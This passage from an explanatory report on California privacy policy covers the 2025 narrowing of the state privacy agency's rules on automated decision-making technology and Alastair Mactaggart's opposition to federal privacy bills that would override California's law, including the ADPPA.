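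The estimate also forecast gains later on. Worthe quoted a letter from the state's Department of Finance in which the effect on California's output ranged from a loss of $30 billion to a gain of $280 billion. He asked what such a wide range could mean. Laird admitted that the economists had little data, and staff said Colorado could not estimate the cost of its own risk assessments.

According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2025), staff lowered their estimate of first-year costs by about 64 percent after the revisions, from $3.5 billion to roughly $1.3 billion. They estimated that at most 10 percent of the businesses under the CCPA would have to follow the ADMT rules. Their earlier scenarios had used 25, 50 and 100 percent because so many businesses advertise to their customers. Part of the reduction came from giving smaller firms until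 2030 to complete their first cybersecurity audit, and part from a new assumption that all the businesses already had basic security measures.

By July the projected ten-year cost had fallen from more than $10 billion to $4.8 billion, and the agency expected the rules to increase employment from 2035. Mactaggart's complaint about cost was a good reason to simplify the rules but a weaker argument against regulating automated decisions, since much of the cost came from audits.

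### Three definitions of ADMT

The November 2024 draft defined automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that replaced human decisions or "substantially facilitated" them. In April 2025, staff offered the board three alternative definitions. A bank that uses software to score loan applications shows how they differ.

| Definition | Who or what it came from | Loan officer weighs the score with other evidence | Loan officer approves every result unread |
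|---|---|---|---|
| Technology that assists a human decision | Civil society groups, using California's definition for state agencies | Covered | Covered |
| Technology used without meaningful human involvement | Colorado's rules and European guidance | Not covered | Covered |
| Solely automated technology, without human oversight | Business groups | Not covered | Open to dispute |

Urban used a medical example to argue against the third. She had read about a health insurer whose software prepared batches of claim decisions for a doctor to sign. One doctor had signed 60,000 in a month, or about one every ten seconds of normal working time. She offered the case only as an illustration, because the CCPA exempts this kind of data. She said that if the law applied only to "solely" automated decisions, a signature like that would defeat its purpose. Mactaggart agreed that such a case had "clearly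 got to be covered".

Earlier that day he had said he regretted leaving the word "solely" out of Proposition 24 ("I wish we hadn't"), because he thought the agency was using the omission to regulate far more than privacy. The second definition narrowed the rules without reopening the loophole he had wanted to close. It covered the doctor, but the ADMT rules would not apply at all to a business whose employees really made the decisions. It also drew on European guidance about when a decision counts as solely automated, so it came close to the GDPR's limit without using the word "solely".

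Mactaggart still found the proposed test of human involvement vague and preferred Colorado's phrase "meaningful consideration". Staff explained that California law required them to spell out such phrases. He was willing to put the second definition to the public, and the board chose it by consensus. The May text requires the person involved to know how to interpret the technology's output, to review it along with other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision.

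### How the changes affect three people

A job applicant keeps most of her protection under the final rules if she is rejected without anyone reading her application. Worthe asked about a would-be truck driver who admits to a drunk-driving offense on a form and is automatically rejected. Staff said the draft covered this as a significant decision, and the final rules do too. The employer must notify the applicant, and she can ask for an explanation. But the employer need not offer an opt-out if it lets her appeal to a qualified person. It also need not offer one if it uses the software only to assess applicants and the software works as intended and does not discriminate, a test that software rejecting people for their names would fail. The rules changed more for applicants whom software only ranks. The November draft could cover them, but under the final definition they have no ADMT rights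 if a recruiter properly reviews the ranking and makes the choice.

A longer dispute was over the November draft's listing of the "allocation or assignment of work" as a significant decision. Mactaggart quoted a company's comment that Californians had received 660 million work assignments in a year, and that everyone passed over for each one might also claim to have been subject to a decision. He saw a big difference between losing a job and missing a pickup from DoorDash. Liebert wanted to hear more from workers before deleting anything, and Mactaggart suggested treating gig work separately from permanent jobs. The final text still counts assigning work to employees as a significant decision. An employed delivery driver therefore gets notice and an explanation, but the employer can refuse an opt-out if the software only assigns work, does so as intended and does not discriminate.

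A customer who sees a hotel advertisement loses the most from the changes. If a hotel chain used her past stays to choose the advertisement, the November draft would have given her notice, an opt-out and an explanation, and required the chain to assess the risk. The final ADMT rules give her none of these. If the advertisement relies on data from other companies' websites, she can still use her existing right to opt out of sharing, and the business that shares the data must do a risk assessment.

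### The final rules and the reaction

The board also removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods or services from the list of significant decisions. Profiling at work, at school or in public no longer triggers the ADMT rules, though some of it still requires a risk assessment. The revised text covers public places only if they are sensitive locations.

Industry comments had shaped many of the options that staff presented in April. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the agency later that month in support of narrower rules, but the board had already agreed on the main cuts.

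In July Mactaggart called himself a "strong supporter" of the result (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). After talking to staff, he thought some of the remaining complaints were unwarranted and asked staff to publish a guide explaining why. He also said that businesses needed certainty nearly five years after the vote on Proposition 24, and that the board could change anything that proved unworkable. The state's Office of Administrative Law approved the rules in September 2025. Businesses have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the part on automated decision-making.

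Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told the board that she was "deeply disappointed at the substantial weakening" of the rules. She spoke for a coalition of 70 labor and civil society groups, and said the agency had adopted none of the recommendations in the coalition's January letter. Urban answered critics of the cuts by calling the rules a floor that the board could build on. The California Hispanic Chambers of Commerce welcomed the new definition and the removal of behavioral advertising, but wanted a single compliance date for the whole package.

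## Why does he oppose a federal privacy law that overrides California's?

Mactaggart objects to preemption, not to a federal privacy law as such. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject.

Congress can set a minimum standard (a "floor") that states may exceed, or a maximum (a "ceiling") that they may not. Suppose a federal law gave businesses 90 days to delete a person's data on request, while California's gave them 45. Californians could still insist on 45 days if the federal law were a floor, but if it were a ceiling they might have to wait up to 90, and their legislature could not shorten the deadline.

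Mactaggart's demands have hardened since he told The Intercept (2018) that politicians of either party would find it hard to "gut what our legislators voted for unanimously". In March 2019 he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that any federal bill should contain "at least the same protections" for Californians. A single national law as strong as California's could have met that demand. By August 2022 his group was asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed, however strong it was.

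Proposition 24 helps explain the change. Since 2020 it has barred California's legislators from weakening the state's privacy law without voters' approval. Congress can weaken its own statutes by an ordinary vote, so no federal law could give Californians quite the same security. Californians for Consumer Privacy (2022) called this difference "THE most important distinction in this entire debate".

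### The American Data Privacy and Protection Act

Frank Pallone, a Democrat, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, introduced the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) in the House in June 2022. Earlier bills had stalled over whether to override state laws and whether to let individuals sue. The ADPPA did both, as a compromise between the parties.

The bill would have let businesses collect and use personal data only as far as necessary to provide what a customer had asked for, or for one of 17 listed purposes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), businesses would generally have needed consent to share sensitive data with other companies. The bill would have given people the right to see, correct and delete their data and to refuse targeted advertising, which it would have banned for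 anyone under 17. It would also have prohibited discriminatory uses of data and required large companies to assess the potential harms of their algorithms.

The preemption clause of the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) barred states from keeping or adopting any law "covered by the provisions of this Act" or by regulations under it. It exempted several kinds of state law, including those on civil rights, employees' privacy and facial recognition. It also preserved Californians' right to sue over data breaches and let the California Privacy Protection Agency enforce the federal law as it would enforce the state's.

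Californians for Consumer Privacy said the bill would override everything in California's law except the right to sue over breaches. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* called such claims overstated. The Supreme Court has read "covering" language to displace a state rule only if federal law "substantially subsume[s]" the rule's subject. But Brookings accepted that the bill would displace the right to stop the sale of data, the browser signal for exercising that right, and the rights to see and delete data. Federal versions would replace them, and the agency would lose its power to write rules on them.

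It was less clear whether the right to opt out of automated decisions would survive. EPIC thought it would, because the ADPPA contained no such right. That was plausible, but the bill regulated algorithms that make decisions or help people make them, so a company could have argued that it covered the subject. State rules on automated decisions about workers were more likely to survive, because the bill excluded most employee data, including job applications, and preserved state laws protecting employees. Much of what the agency later required of employers would probably have remained in force.

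The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2 on July 20, 2022. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, had proposed an amendment to preserve any state law that protected consumers better, but only Californians voted for it. Jan Schakowsky, one of the bill's sponsors, called the idea "a poison pill" because it would probably have led Republicans to withdraw their support.

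House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also a Californian, said that states "must be allowed to address rapid changes in technology". The bill never reached a floor vote and expired in January 2023. Brookings blamed California's lobbying for the impasse in the House. The bill might have failed anyway, because Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to its "major enforcement holes".

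### The campaign against the bill

Mactaggart said that large technology companies would accept a weak national law "in return for eliminating the one law they fear — California's" (Kemp, 2022, *Big Tech Wolf in Sheep's Clothing?*). When he joined the agency's board in October 2022, he called the federal bill a "real threat" to privacy.

Before Mactaggart arrived, the agency's board had voted unanimously on July 28 to oppose the ADPPA and any other bill that sought to preempt California's law (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2022). The agency still had close ties to his campaign through Ashkan Soltani, then its executive director, who had been Mactaggart's consultant on the 2018 initiative. Soltani called the ADPPA "a trap" because it would stop states from improving on its protections as technology changed.

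Tom Kemp, who became the agency's executive director in 2025, made the same point by comparing privacy law to fuel standards. He imagined that most states required cars to do 22 miles per gallon and California required 27, and asked whether an environmentalist would accept a national standard of 30 if no state could ever set its own again and Congress might not update it for 30 years. Mactaggart's group cited a real law that Congress had neglected to update, a 1986 act that let police obtain emails without a warrant once they had been stored for more than 180 days.

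The privacy scholar Daniel Solove shared this worry, although he gave the ADPPA a B+. In an exchange with him on TeachPrivacy, the privacy lawyer Omer Tene argued that Congress would never pass a privacy law without preemption, so the alternative was "no federal law to update in 20 years". At the time, 45 states had no comprehensive privacy law. Mactaggart's group acknowledged that there was "much to like" in the bill for many Americans, but said California should not have to go backward to help them. This is a fair answer on behalf of Californians, but it left people in other states waiting for a law that Congress still hadn't passed by April 2026.

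His group also said that federal laws on medical, financial and credit data set minimum standards that states could exceed. Brookings replied that the credit reporting law does override state law, and that the others each cover a single industry. With two comprehensive laws, someone would have to decide which protected people better overall, and the argument over the ADPPA showed how hard that would be.

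### Which law was stronger?

EPIC and two other groups compared the ADPPA with California's law on 25 points and found the ADPPA stronger on 14, California's law stronger on two, and the two about equal on the rest. Stacey Gray of the Future of Privacy Forum thought the bill "significantly stronger" in nearly every way, according to the group's *ADPPA Would Surpass California's Laws, but Improvements Remain*. Jon Leibowitz, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), urged the California Privacy Protection Agency's board to improve the bill instead of opposing it, according to Mintz's *California Privacy Protection Agency Unanimously Opposes the American Data Privacy and Protection* (2022).

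Californians for Consumer Privacy answered the comparison line by line. It conceded outright that the ADPPA was better on two points: its ban on targeted advertising to minors and its provision letting people use a single request to have all registered data brokers delete their data. It disputed most of the other points.

**Limits on collecting data.** The ADPPA's limits were stronger than those in California's law, which depend on the purposes a business states. Under California's law, a flashlight app that announced it was collecting users' locations to sell them could argue that it was complying, and users would have to opt out. Under the ADPPA, the app would have had to show that collecting precise locations was strictly necessary for the flashlight or for a listed purpose such as security. It would also have needed consent to pass them on. Mactaggart's group objected that targeted advertising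 was a listed purpose, but the bill allowed it only with data a business had already collected lawfully, and people could opt out. California's privacy agency was, however, drafting rules to tie collection to what consumers would reasonably expect.

**Civil rights.** The ADPPA would have banned uses of data that discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics, even unintentionally. California's privacy law had no such ban, and the state's general civil rights law applied only to intentional discrimination. Mactaggart's group admitted that the bill was "more protective in terms of traditional civil rights" but still rated the laws roughly equal. It argued that the ADPPA would let companies charge more for privacy, making privacy a right for the wealthy. Mactaggart had dismissed the same complaint when critics made it about Proposition 24. California did have an extra safeguard against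 "coercive" price incentives, but this did not make up for the lack of a ban on discriminatory uses of data.

If an app ignored a woman's refusal and sold her location, California's law gave her no right to sue. The ADPPA would have, starting two years after it took effect, unless the business was very small. Mactaggart's group called this a private right of action "in name only", since she would have to prove damages and notify regulators first. But she could also have sought a court order and her legal costs. California's law was better on data breaches, where victims can sue without proving harm, but the bill preserved that right. The group correctly noted that the bill preserved it only as it stood in November 2020, before genetic data was added.

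The group also warned that the ADPPA would not cover a phone company that sold customers' locations to the government. That was wrong about the version the committee approved, which exempted government contractors only when they handled data on the government's behalf, not when they sold their own data.

His objection is stronger on automated decisions, because the ADPPA gave people no right to opt out of them or learn the logic behind them. It also holds on enforcement, because the bill gave the FTC large new duties without guaranteeing money for them. The group calculated that the FTC would need nearly $100 million a year to match California's spending per resident. EPIC, quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's *One out of six ain't good*, thought "minor amendments" could fix the few areas where California was stronger. Even with those amendments, Congress could have weakened the federal law later.

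### The bills of 2024 and 2026

In April 2024 Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers proposed the American Privacy Rights Act, which would also have overridden most state privacy laws. Mactaggart, by then on the agency's board, told a meeting that it was "once again" something of "a wolf in sheep's clothing", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Agency Talks Specter of Federal Preemption*. He worried about loopholes businesses could exploit. The chair, Jennifer Urban, said Congress should set a floor, as California's voters had.

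That June the bill's drafters removed its sections on civil rights and algorithms to satisfy Republicans, and dozens of groups objected or withdrew their support. The House committee canceled its session on the bill, which expired in January 2025. Supporters of the ADPPA had defended preemption as a concession needed to get stronger protections, but this bill kept much of the preemption without some of the most important protections.

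In April 2026 the California Privacy Protection Agency opposed another House bill, the SECURE Data Act, in its letter *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026). The letter is a statement of the agency's position, not a personal statement by Mactaggart. Attorney General Rob Bonta and other officials also objected, warning that some health and biometric data could lose protection, according to a news report on ArcaMax.

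This time EPIC sided with California, telling Congress that weak rules combined with broad preemption were "worse than no federal data privacy law at all". EPIC had been willing to give up state laws in exchange for the ADPPA's protections, but not for this bill's. Mactaggart's demand that federal law set a minimum that states could exceed would rule out overriding state laws in either bill.

### Do broad state rules invite preemption?

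On April 4, 2025, Mactaggart argued against his own agency's draft rules, warning the board that overreach would encourage federal preemption. The argument is plausible, because costly rules give national companies a reason to lobby Congress and give its members an example of overreach.

But companies wanted preemption long before the agency drafted these rules. The ACLU of Northern California's *Big Tech is Trying to Burn Privacy to the Ground* called it the industry's "holy grail", and the ADPPA included it in 2022.

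The pressure continued after the board agreed to the main cuts at that April meeting. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI and automated decision systems for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, three weeks before the board adopted the narrower rules. In December President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a federal law to override them. The SECURE Data Act followed in 2026.

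These events give little sign that restraint by one state agency affected what Congress or the White House did. The House provision targeted state regulation of automated decisions in general, so it would probably have blocked the narrow rules as well as the broad ones. Still, the events don't disprove his argument, since broader rules might have provoked a stronger reaction or cost California allies in the Senate.
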